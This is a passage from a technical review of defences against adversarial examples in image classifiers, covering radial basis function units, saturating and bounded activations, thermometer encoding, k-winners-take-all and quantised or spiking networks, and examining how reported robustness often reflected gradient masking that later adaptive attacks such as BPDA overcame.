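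The transfer results fit the 2014 explanation better. Only 0.55% of the FGSM examples made on the softmax network fooled the strict, noise-trained distance network, which rejected another 58.8%. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also found that two distance networks could have different adversarial examples even if they differed only in their random starting weights. However, 86.6% of the examples made on the strict network fooled the softmax network, but that figure comes from only about 15 examples, and their changes averaged about half the brightness range.

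### Units that respond to the largest difference

De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced every unit in the network, not just those in the last layer. The new units also measure distance differently:

φ(x) = exp(−max_i (u_i(x_i − w_i))²)

The centre is w, and each input has its own non-negative scale factor u_i. The unit uses only the largest scaled difference between x and w, instead of adding up the differences. De Alfaro compared the unit to a logical AND, because its output is high only if every important input is close to its stored value. Some layers use one minus this output, which behaves like an OR.

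The point of the maximum is to stop small changes from adding up. Let r be the largest value of u_i|x_i − w_i|, so the output is exp(−r²). An attacker who moves every input by at most ε changes each u_i|x_i − w_i| by at most εu_i, and so changes r by at most εu_max, where u_max is the largest scale factor. The slope of exp(−r²) has size 2r·exp(−r²). Its derivative, 2(1 − 2r²)exp(−r²), is zero at r = 1/√2, where the slope reaches its maximum of √(2/e), or about 0.858. The unit's greatest sensitivity is therefore

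s = √(2/e) · u_max.

The number of inputs does not appear in this formula, so if u_max is 3, a budget of 0.25 shifts the output by at most 0.64 whether the image has 784 pixels or 40,000. For the linear unit with weights of size 0.05, the shift is 9.8 with 784 pixels and 500 with 40,000. An RBF unit that uses straight-line distance falls in between. Its greatest slope is √(2/e) times the square root of the sum of the u_i², and this grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

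The paper prints the sensitivity as (2/e)·u_max², the square of the correct value, which is apparently a misprint. De Alfaro bounded a four-layer network's sensitivity by multiplying the sensitivities of its layers, and reported 43.72 for scale factors limited to 3. That is close to the correct formula's maximum of (0.858 × 3)⁴ = 43.8, whereas the printed formula would give up to about 1,900.

Neither value proves that the network is robust. With a budget of 0.3, a sensitivity of 43.72 allows the output to change by 13, but the output can only range from 0 to 1. De Alfaro also found the bound unhelpful for comparing different kinds of network. Adding a penalty during training cut the bound for a ReLU network from about 275,000 to a few hundred, but the network remained very vulnerable to FGSM.

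The true gradient is usually tiny, so De Alfaro replaced two derivatives in the gradient calculation used for training, without changing the network's outputs. The first was the derivative of exp(−z), which has size exp(−z), or about 0.0001 at z = 9. Its substitute, 1/√(1 + z), is 0.32 there. The second was the derivative of the maximum, which normally passes a gradient only to the largest input. Its substitute also passes some to inputs close to the largest. A network with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units reached 96.79% accuracy on MNIST with the substitute gradients and 86.35% with the true ones. The best arrangement of AND and OR layers reached 96.96%, about the same as a sigmoid network (96.88%) and somewhat below a ReLU network (98.62%).

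The method also worked on a deeper network, which reached 95.53% accuracy, while a sigmoid network of the same shape stayed at 11.24%, barely better than guessing. This is some evidence that better optimisation can make more nonlinear models trainable, as was hoped in 2014.

### Attacking with the substitute gradients

With a budget of 0.3, the new network kept 94.90% accuracy under FGSM, 93.27% under ten-step iterated FGSM and 93.32% under PGD with 20 random restarts. The PGD figure is the least convincing evidence of robustness because the same attack also failed against the ordinary, undefended ReLU network, leaving it with 67.40% accuracy, while iterated FGSM reduced it to 0.06%. De Alfaro's version of PGD followed the gradient itself instead of its signs, so it concentrated on the few pixels with the largest gradients.

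The two FGSM figures have a different problem, which comes from the design of the units. Each unit's true gradient passes through only one of its inputs, so tracing an output back through the four layers leads to one unit in each layer and finally to one pixel. With ten outputs, the gradient of the loss is nonzero for at most ten of the 784 pixels, unless several inputs tie for the maximum. FGSM leaves every other pixel unchanged, but the linear argument depends on changing hundreds of pixels at once.

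De Alfaro acknowledged that the gradient near real images gave little information about where adversarial examples might be, and wrote that even random noise was a better attack than FGSM. Noise beating FGSM would be a clear sign of masking, but in the reported results FGSM was the stronger attack at a budget of 0.3. The network kept 94.90% accuracy under FGSM and 96.23% under noise.

An attacker can also use the substitute gradients, which is a form of BPDA. In *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) tried this attack on the same units, which they renamed "max of weighted distance" units. The table shows their reported accuracies, in per cent, at a budget of 0.3.

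| Attack | ReLU network | New units, true gradient | New units, substitute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.62 | 96.96 | 96.96 |
| FGSM | 1.98 | 94.90 | 85.88 |
| Iterated FGSM, 10 steps | 0.06 | 93.27 | 78.92 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 81.20 | 92.30 | 90.70 |

Under iterated FGSM, the error rate rose from about 7% to 21%. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 78.92% and probably lower, because the attack took only ten steps from a single starting point and BPDA often needs many more. PGD was still not working properly, since even with 100 restarts it left the ReLU network at 81.20% accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues did not report a transfer attack or a gradient-free attack. Still, the gap between 78.92% and 0.06% is large, so some of the resistance may be real.

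If radial basis function units do resist adversarial examples, part of that resistance may come from the MNIST images. Almost every pixel in these images is close to black or white, so a network can ignore moderate changes in brightness without losing much information. De Alfaro used this fact to limit the scale factors to 3. When the limit was 10, the network was less robust under PGD, although a small penalty on sensitivity during training restored most of the lost robustness. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so the same approach may not work as well for them.

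Agrawal and colleagues also reported a guarantee that accuracy would stay above 83% for any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. They calculated the range of values that each unit could take and checked whether the correct class always had the highest output. But the formula they printed for the lower end of the range is wrong, because it uses the largest of the values that a unit's inputs would produce separately, when the unit outputs the smallest. If one input would give 0.9 and the other 0.1, the unit outputs 0.1, but the formula puts the lower limit at 0.9. Their program may have used the correct formula, but the 83% needs to be recalculated before anyone relies on it as a guarantee.

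### Beyond MNIST

In *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019) added RBF units to convolutional networks and trained all the parts together. The RBF units use a learned distance that can give more weight to some features than others. The network uses their outputs in addition to the ordinary features, so an attacker can still work through the ordinary part.

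On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the modified network kept 85.8% accuracy under FGSM, 78.9% under five-step iterated FGSM and 64.3% under a ten-step attack with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. An ordinary network had less than 10% under all three. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argued that masking did not explain the improvement, partly because the network also resisted gradient-free attacks. But one of those attacks, SPSA, reduced accuracy to 70.9%, lower than five-step iterated FGSM did with the same budget. It is a warning sign of masking when a gradient-free attack works better than a gradient-based one.

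More steps would probably have reduced accuracy much further. PGD with 40 steps and a budget of only 0.1 reduced accuracy to 81.6%, a larger drop than FGSM caused with a budget of 0.3. The paper does not give a result for 40-step PGD at 0.3.

The same group tested networks that classify chest X-rays as showing disease or not. Five-step iterated FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74% to 0%, while the version with RBF units fell from 74% to 65%. The test set had 200 images, 107 of them without disease, so a classifier that always predicted "no disease" would score 53.5%. The group also tested networks that outline skin lesions, where 10 attack steps reduced performance by 1.6% with RBF units and by 9.4% with adversarial training. After 30 steps, the drops were 6.4% and 13.5%. Performance was still falling for both, so these figures do not show where it would level off.

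Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, tested RBF units on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed for their defence. They found typical 3 × 3-pixel patches by clustering patches from unaltered training images, and stored these in the RBF units: 24 for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10. The defence compares each patch of a new image with the stored patches and rebuilds it as a weighted average of them, giving closer matches more weight. It adds random noise to the stored patches during this step. An ordinary convolutional network then classifies the rebuilt image.

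Their adaptive attack used the real defence to compute the output, left out the noise when computing gradients, and averaged over 50 random draws. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, a network trained only on unaltered images kept 78.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 39.4% under the adaptive attack. Examples transferred from an undefended network were almost as effective, leaving 39.6%, so the higher accuracy under PGD was due to masking. A second network kept 88.4% under the adaptive attack, about the same as the 88.6% that Nandy and colleagues list for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. But the second network's training images included random noise and some stored adversarial perturbations, so the RBF units do not account for all of its robustness.

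The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence for RBF units on colour photographs. With a budget of 0.031, the network trained only on unaltered images kept 46.6% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, and the second network kept 46.2%, compared with the 44.7% listed for adversarial training. Both RBF networks classified about 85% of unaltered images correctly, and training the second took about one-seventh as long as adversarial training.

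However, much of this resistance came from the noise, not the distance units. Removing the noise lowered the second network's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 46.2% to 20.9%. An undefended network had 0% accuracy, so comparing patches may still have helped, but 20.9% is less than half of what adversarial training achieved.

Even the 46.2% may be too high. With the noise off, Carlini–Wagner left 20.9% accuracy, far less than the 51.1% left by PGD. With the noise on, Carlini–Wagner did more damage than the adaptive attack, which left 49.8%, even though Carlini–Wagner did not account for the noise when generating its examples. The natural next test is to run Carlini–Wagner while averaging over the noise, which Nandy and colleagues do not report doing.

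## Do saturating activations resist?

Like an RBF unit far from its centre, a saturated sigmoid or a switched-off ReLU is flat or nearly flat. A small change in its input should therefore have little or no effect on its output, instead of adding up through the network. For example, changing the input z of a sigmoid by 1 changes its output by 0.23 at z = 0, but by less than 0.0001 at z = 10.

Saturation helps against random faults. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compared how well different activations tolerate flipped bits in a network's stored parameters. ReLU tolerated them least, and step functions, which are flat everywhere except at the jump, tolerated them best. Attacks are harder to resist than random faults because an attacker chooses changes that all push a unit the same way and can carry it across the steep part of its curve.

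### Training a network into saturation

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took the idea from neuroscience. Biological neurons receive inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. Voltages can add up as they spread along a dendrite, but its switch-like ion channels limit the number of inputs that add linearly to tens or hundreds. Many parts of a dendrite are therefore far below or far above their threshold, where a small change has little effect.

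Nayebi and Ganguli did not copy this biology directly. They trained ordinary networks with a penalty that Goroshin and LeCun had designed in 2013 for autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input. The training loss becomes

L + λ Σ φ(z),

where the sum covers the input z of every unit in every layer, including the logits. For a ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), the distance to the flat part. For a sigmoid, φ(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is the slope itself.

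The penalty hinders training because saturated units pass back almost no gradient. Nayebi and Ganguli therefore had to start with λ = 0 and raise it gradually. For the sigmoid network, they raised it to 1.74 in steps of 0.001. The ReLU network took about 400 steps to reach only 4 × 10⁻⁸, while the convolutional network, which also used ReLUs, took a single step to reach 10⁻⁵.

The networks were tested on MNIST against FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.25. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then under attack. The adversarially trained networks had FGSM examples in their training data, while the saturated ones did not.

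| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6 / 0 | 92.27 / 81.71 | 97.01 / 94.43 |
| ReLU | 98.1 / 0.41 | 92.29 / 91.04 | 95.24 / 94.59 |
| Convolutional | 99.35 / 5.62 | 99.32 / 83.83 | 99.33 / 98.45 |

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks that pushed an image towards a chosen wrong class. With the optimiser Adam, they could usually fool an ordinary network in fewer than ten steps. In several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they could not fool the saturated sigmoid network even after 30 million steps. L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, always fooled the ordinary network. It usually failed to fool the saturated network within 1,000 steps, even when they started from the images that network classified least confidently. With the images classified most confidently, it succeeded in only five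 cases.

### Gradients that had rounded to zero

Brendel and Bethge argued in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (April 2017) that the attacks had failed for numerical reasons. They trained their own sigmoid and ReLU networks with the saturation penalty and looked at the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, 98.2% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. The remaining entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than usual. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

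To get a usable gradient, they reduced the gain of the sigmoids, which is the factor g in σ(gz). Suppose a unit has z = 40. With g = 1, its output differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away, so the computed slope is zero. With g = 0.2, the sigmoid receives 8 instead of 40 and outputs 0.9997, but the slope is about 0.00007, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Because the output has barely changed, the new gradient is the gradient of nearly the same network. Its small size does not matter because FGSM uses only the signs.

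Brendel and Bethge computed the perturbation with the network's gain reduced, then applied it to the original saturated network. The sigmoid network's accuracy was 96.6% under ordinary FGSM and 1.7% under the modified attack. The ReLU network saturated in the softmax, so they scaled down its output layer, much like dividing enlarged logits by a constant. That network's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

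The change in gain was sometimes large. For the sigmoid network, the attack worked well at gains below about 0.001, and above that, zeros began to appear in the gradient. At a gain of 0.001, a unit stays close to 0 or 1 only if its original input was in the thousands. But the attack does not require the activations to stay the same. The altered images fooled the network at its full gain, so the network was not actually robust.

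Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code and could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. The two sigmoid networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images (97.2% and 97.01%), but the rebuilt ReLU network was more accurate than the original (98.1% and 95.24%). Brendel and Bethge did not rebuild the convolutional network, which had the best results. Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published a reply.

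The original experiments show a warning sign of masking. Nayebi and Ganguli describe their iterative attacks as having no perturbation budget, yet 30 million steps did not turn a 3 into an image that the network labelled as a 7. This supports Brendel and Bethge's explanation for the original sigmoid network, but it does not show how small a successful perturbation would have been.

### Large weights make saturation easy

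A network can satisfy the saturation penalty without becoming any harder to fool. In the earlier MNIST example, an attacker could shift a unit's weighted sum, z, by 9.8. If that unit is a sigmoid with z = 2, the attack moves z to −7.8. Multiplying the unit's weights and bias by 10 raises z to 20 and reduces the slope from 0.1 to 0.000000002, so the penalty almost vanishes. But the attacker's shift also grows tenfold, to 98, which moves z from 20 to −78, at the sigmoid's other flat end.

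Nayebi and Ganguli's measurements fit this account. The weights in their saturated networks covered a wider range than those in ordinary ones and included more extreme values. Nayebi and Ganguli also gradually blended images of one digit into images of another and tracked the output. An ordinary network's output changed smoothly, while the saturated network's stayed flat for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They took the flat stretches as a sign of robustness. But an attacker would choose a different direction from the straight path between two digits, and the output may switch much sooner in that direction.

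Fontana (2021), in *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons*, identified large weights as the weakness of the saturation defence and tried the defence again with limits on the weights. Each unit's positive weights had to sum to 1, and its negative weights to no less than −1. Changing every input by ε can then shift the weighted sum by at most 2ε, however many inputs there are. Training also rewarded saturation and favoured units whose inputs tend to be active together.

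On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.25, Fontana's network kept 76.9% accuracy under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while an ordinary network kept 0.2% under FGSM. It classified 96.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary network. PGD did more damage than FGSM at every budget, as expected when attacks can use the gradients. This result is more credible than the 2017 one, but Fontana did not report a transfer attack or a gradient-free attack. The experiment also changed several things at once, and the limit on the weights may have contributed more to the network's resistance than the saturation did.

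### Do heavy-tailed weights protect a linear classifier?

The weights of the saturated networks also had heavy tails, meaning most were close to zero and a few were very large. Nayebi and Ganguli argued that such weights protect even a linear classifier, which has no flat parts.

Their example has two classes, each with a stored pattern, w₁ or w₂. The patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The classifier multiplies the input by each pattern, entry by entry, adds up the results, and picks the class with the higher total. If the input is w₁ itself, the scores are 1 and 0. The attacker's best perturbation is ε · sign(w₂ − w₁), which closes the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w₂ − w₁. The attack therefore succeeds once ε exceeds

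ε_min = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁.

The numerator is 1, so the ratio depends only on the denominator. The absolute values of the entries in a vector of length 1 sum to √n if all n entries are equal in size, but to 1 if only one is nonzero. Heavy-tailed weights are closer to the second case, so they make the denominator smaller and the attacker needs a larger budget.

Nayebi and Ganguli drew random patterns with 20,000 entries and divided ε_min by the average size of an entry in w₁ to compare the perturbation with the input. They reported that this ratio was almost 40% higher with heavy-tailed weights than with Gaussian weights. With weights drawn from a layer of the saturated network, the ratio was up to 300% higher than with weights from the same layer of an ordinary network.

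The formula is correct, but the example is weak evidence about real classifiers. With Gaussian weights the ratio is already about 1.11, so the attacker has to change every entry by more than its typical size. A change that large is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The reported 40% also looks too high. For the heaviest tails in their family of distributions, the ratio is 1.36, an increase of 22%. Only about 8% of that is a rise in ε_min itself. The rest occurs because the input is a copy of the weights, so its average entry shrinks as the tails get heavier.

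### Putting a ceiling on ReLU

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, made a smaller change to the unit. Their bounded ReLU computes min(max(0, z), t), so it matches a ReLU up to the ceiling t and is flat above it. They reasoned that a perturbation can grow from layer to layer in a ReLU network and that a ceiling would stop this growth.

They supported the idea with a bound on how much an output can change. In a ReLU network, this bound depends on the learned weights and may be huge. With units that can only output values between 0 and t, no output can change by more than t, whatever the weights are. This follows directly from the units' range and gives little protection, because it still allows an attacker to switch every unit from one extreme to the other.

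On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, a convolutional network with bounded units (t = 1) kept 87.74% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 73.88% for the same network with ReLUs. But in a network with a shortcut between layers, the bounded version did slightly worse, at 58.51% compared with 61.88%. The full defence also trained the network on images with Gaussian noise.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt this defence from its description because they could not obtain the code. They used an attack that searches for the smallest change, measured as straight-line distance, that makes the network assign an image to a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded on every image without being adapted to the defence. The table gives the average size of the change over the first 1,000 test images.

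| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| ReLU, trained with noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Bounded ReLU, trained with noise | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The ceiling alone made the attacker's task about 5% harder on MNIST and 4% harder on CIFAR-10. Noise helped more, and adding the ceiling to it made almost no difference. Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed only that attacks on their full defence would become visible, but Carlini and Wagner found the altered images no easier to spot than those used against an undefended network. The two groups measured perturbations differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a gain of 14 percentage points under FGSM and almost none under a stronger attack suggests that the ceiling mainly hindered FGSM.

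### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have not shown that saturating units improve robustness. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) tested eleven activations, including HardTanh, in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. HardTanh is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range. After 200 epochs at a fixed learning rate, the HardTanh network had 58.54% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, compared with 67.96% for ReLU. It was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 72.56% compared with 77.08%.

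In a second experiment with 100 epochs, the order under attack reversed, with HardTanh at 59.09% accuracy under FGSM and ReLU at 49.88%. But HardTanh's accuracy on unaltered images was only 59.18%, so the attack lowered it by just 0.09 percentage points, which suggests that FGSM was barely working. Dang and colleagues used no other attack to compare the activations, and they added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt a perturbation computed without that noise.

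elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, studied networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. They tested about 2,200 configurations with ReLU, tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) or ELU, which is straight for positive inputs and levels off for negative ones. FGSM and two iterative attacks succeeded much less often against ReLU than against tanh or ELU, at every depth from one to five hidden layers. This is the opposite of what the linear argument predicts. It does not establish that ReLU is safer, though, because all three attacks rely on gradients and a switched-off ReLU has a gradient of zero. Nor did the experiment push the tanh units into saturation, so many may have stayed on the steep part of the curve.

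### Flat at the input or flat over the whole budget

A zero gradient at an input protects a unit only if the output also stays the same at every other input the attacker can reach within the budget. Suppose a unit reads a single pixel and outputs 0 below a brightness of 0.4, 1 above 0.6, and a straight line in between. If the attacker can change the brightness by up to 0.3, a pixel at 0.05 can rise only to 0.35, so the output stays at 0. A pixel at 0.35 also starts where the gradient is zero, but it can rise to 0.65, which changes the output from 0 to 1.

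A unit with many inputs stays on the flat part of its activation function if the largest possible shift, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, is smaller than the distance to the edge of that part. Nayebi and Ganguli's penalty did not account for that sum.

Adversarial training can produce units that pass this test. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each had a single nonzero weight, so with the ReLU it computed max(0, αx − β) for one pixel at a time. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a perturbation limit of 0.3, an attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so the output stays at zero. Small changes to many pixels cannot add up in such a filter because it has only one input.

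It is less clear how much these thresholds help without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand and trained it normally, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. But *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed thresholds improved robustness in every setting tested, including ordinary training. The two results are compatible if thresholds remove only part of the perturbation. Grey pixels at the edge of a pen stroke may lie close to a threshold, and bright pixels are still on the sloping part of the ReLU, so changes to these pixels can still reach later layers.

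Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the robust network of Mądry and colleagues did not do much better than turning each pixel either black or white, and that it was highly vulnerable to perturbations measured in other ways.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) traced this vulnerability to the thresholds. An adversarially trained MNIST network kept 91.4% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, but only 11.3% when the limit was a straight-line distance of 2, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. Changing a pixel that much can push it past its threshold. PGD found few such changes because the slope at a black pixel is zero, but attacks that used only the network's predicted labels fooled the network.

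## Do units with steps or jumps resist?

A step function is the extreme case of saturation, because it is flat everywhere except at a threshold, where its output jumps. A network with steps can therefore look very robust under FGSM and PGD, but much of that robustness disappeared when attackers stopped relying on the true gradient.

### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow, who proposed the linear explanation in 2014, later helped design an input encoding meant to break that linearity. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, the first entry is 1 if the brightness is above 0.1, the second is 1 if it is above 0.2, and so on. A pixel with a brightness of 0.66 is above six of these thresholds, so its code is 1111110000.

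An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel's brightness by one weight, so its response to that pixel is a straight line. With the encoding, the layer has ten weights per pixel and can produce any staircase with steps at those thresholds. For example, its response could stay at zero for all dark shades and jump when the brightness passes 0.5.

PGD cannot follow a gradient through the encoding, so Buckman and colleagues built a discrete attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel, the attack scores every level within the perturbation budget. A softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the network receives a blend of the corresponding codes, which varies smoothly with the scores. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, gradually shifts the blend toward the highest-scoring level, and finally uses that level alone.

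Buckman and colleagues reported 79.16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training against LS-PGA, up from 50.00% for the best earlier method. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose only from 93.20% to 94.30%.

The original experiments already showed a sign of masking. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. LS-PGA, a white-box attack, lowered it only to about 80%, so it failed to find adversarial examples for roughly one image in eight where they existed.

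Athalye and colleagues attacked the pixels directly with BPDA, using the slope of a ramp that rises from each entry's threshold:

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

Rounding this ramp up gives back the encoding. The paper says that rounding down does, but that would give all zeros. The error does not affect the attack, which uses only the ramp's slope.

Without adversarial training, the encoded network had kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA with a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 0%, and to 1% with half that budget. With adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under LS-PGA and 30% under BPDA, compared with 47% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no encoding. The encoding made adversarial training less effective because the network had learned to resist LS-PGA and had not been trained on any stronger attack.

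An attacker can also get around the encoding without knowing it is there. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) added random noise to test images, recorded the logits that the adversarially trained thermometer network produced for them, and trained ordinary networks to imitate those logits. Adversarial examples made on four such substitutes fooled the thermometer network on all 100 images tried. The changes had an average straight-line length of 2.79. Moving every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, the most the claimed budget allows, would give a length of 1.72. The attack therefore shows that usable adversarial examples exist, but it is little evidence of how robust the network is within that budget.

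### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, put jumps into every layer of a network to make its adversarial examples hard to find, rather than to eliminate them. Their activation, k-WTA, keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer's outputs are 2.10, 1.90, 1.89 and 0.70, and k is 2. The activation keeps the two largest, 2.10 and 1.90, and sets the rest to 0. If a tiny perturbation lowers the second output to 1.88, the second unit drops from 1.90 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 1.89. The next layer gives these two units different weights, so its outputs can change abruptly, which may reorder the units there as well. Between such switches the network is exactly linear, so it consists of linear pieces, as a ReLU network does, but its pieces do not join up at their edges.

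The jumps are dense because a real layer has many units near the cut-off. Take a layer with 65,536 outputs that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and keep the top 10%. The cut-off is then about 1.28, and about 23 units lie within 0.001 of it. Xiao and colleagues proved a related result for a single layer with random weights. If it has m inputs and keeps a fraction γ of its units, then a change in the input's direction with relative squared size β almost certainly changes the set of winners once the layer's width reaches the order of

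(m/γβ) · log(m/γβ).

A wider layer therefore switches after a smaller change. The theorem covers only random weights, but plots of the trained networks' loss were also very jagged.

Xiao and colleagues argued that jumps do not also ruin training, because different training images mostly activate different units, so a small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few images at a time. They could train the networks normally except when γ was below 0.2, where they started with a larger value and lowered it gradually.

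They tested CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.031. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent for γ = 0.1. The second column of figures gives accuracy under the strongest attack they used, and the last column gives accuracy under an adaptive attack published in 2020.

| Network | Unaltered images | Original attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | – |
| k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
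| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.6 | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Xiao and colleagues had checked whether transferred examples did more damage than white-box attacks, the warning sign that exposed thermometer encoding. They found that transferred examples did much less, leaving the k-WTA network without adversarial training at 62.6% accuracy. But a transfer attack can fail for reasons other than the target's robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that it works only if the two networks are similar enough, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The original tests also did not include an attacker who can query the network, a gap that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) noted as well.

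Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with at most 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's output as they moved an image in small steps in a random direction. The output stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there, and jumped again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient describes only the current plateau, which is much smaller than the change the attacker is allowed to make.

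Their adaptive attack ignored the plateaus by estimating the average slope over the whole region. At each of 100 steps, it sampled 20,000 random perturbations, about as large as the budget, and combined the results into one direction. The text describes a black-box attack that compares loss values at different points, but the printed formula averages gradients. The difference matters in principle because if the loss changes only in jumps between perfectly flat steps, every gradient is zero and their average gives no direction. Comparing loss values on distant steps would still show which way the loss increases.

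The attack reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy from 13.1% to 0%. It reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from 50.0%, the figure Tramèr and colleagues quote for the original claim, to 0.16%. The attack takes about two million evaluations per image, but needing that much computation does not make the network robust. The second result is more damaging because k-WTA removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. PGD could not find adversarial examples during training, so the network did not learn to resist them. The ReLU network's 43.6% might also fall somewhat under a better attack, but adversarial training of ReLU networks has remained effective in independent tests.

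### Rounded activations

A quantised activation rounds its output to one of a few levels, and a binarised activation has only two, such as −1 and 1. Engineers use both to save memory and energy. They might also resist adversarial examples, because rounding should absorb small changes before they add up and leave an attacker with no gradient.

The missing gradient is a weak defence because training needs a gradient too. A common solution is the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope of the rounding as 1 to compute a gradient for updating the weights. BPDA can use the same approximation to update the input instead, so anyone who can train a binarised network this way already has a substitute gradient for attacking it.

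Tramèr and colleagues give an extreme example. Rounding an undefended network's logits very finely, say to the nearest 0.001, changes almost no predictions, but it makes every gradient zero, so a naive PGD attack fails completely. An attacker could still recover the slope by comparing the logits at two points a small distance apart.

Published defences that relied on rounding have also failed. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass a defence that stores each pixel with fewer bits. SafetyNet tries to detect adversarial examples. It rounds the ReLU outputs of a late layer and passes them to a detector built on radial basis functions, so an attacker gets no gradient from either part. Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt SafetyNet for MNIST, rounding each unit's output to one of four levels, and trained substitutes for both the classifier and the detector. They fooled the classifier without alerting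 the detector on 98 of 100 images.

SafetyNet may still have made the attacker's task harder. The average change had a straight-line length of 3.37, compared with 1.57 when Hashemi and colleagues used the same method on an undefended MNIST network, but the two networks differed, and rounding was only one part of SafetyNet. None of these tests used a network with binarised activations throughout, so they show how to get past the missing gradient but do not measure how robust such a network is.

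### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks use step units that accumulate input over time. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model, each unit keeps a running total of its inputs, called its membrane potential. At every time step, part of the potential leaks away and new input arrives. If the total reaches a threshold, the unit fires, sending a 1 to the next layer, and its potential returns to zero. Otherwise it sends a 0.

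Suppose the threshold is 1, half of the potential leaks away at each step, and the input is 0.6. The potential rises to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the unit fires every third step. With an input of 0.45, the potential levels off at 0.9 and the unit never fires.

Since firing has no useful slope, engineers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the missing slope with a bump centred on the threshold. One common choice is a triangle of half-width γ:

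max(γ − |u − V|, 0) / γ²,

where u is the potential and V the threshold. Attackers need a surrogate too, and its width matters. If the bump is too narrow, most units pass back no gradient. If it is too wide, the gradient no longer shows how the loss really changes.

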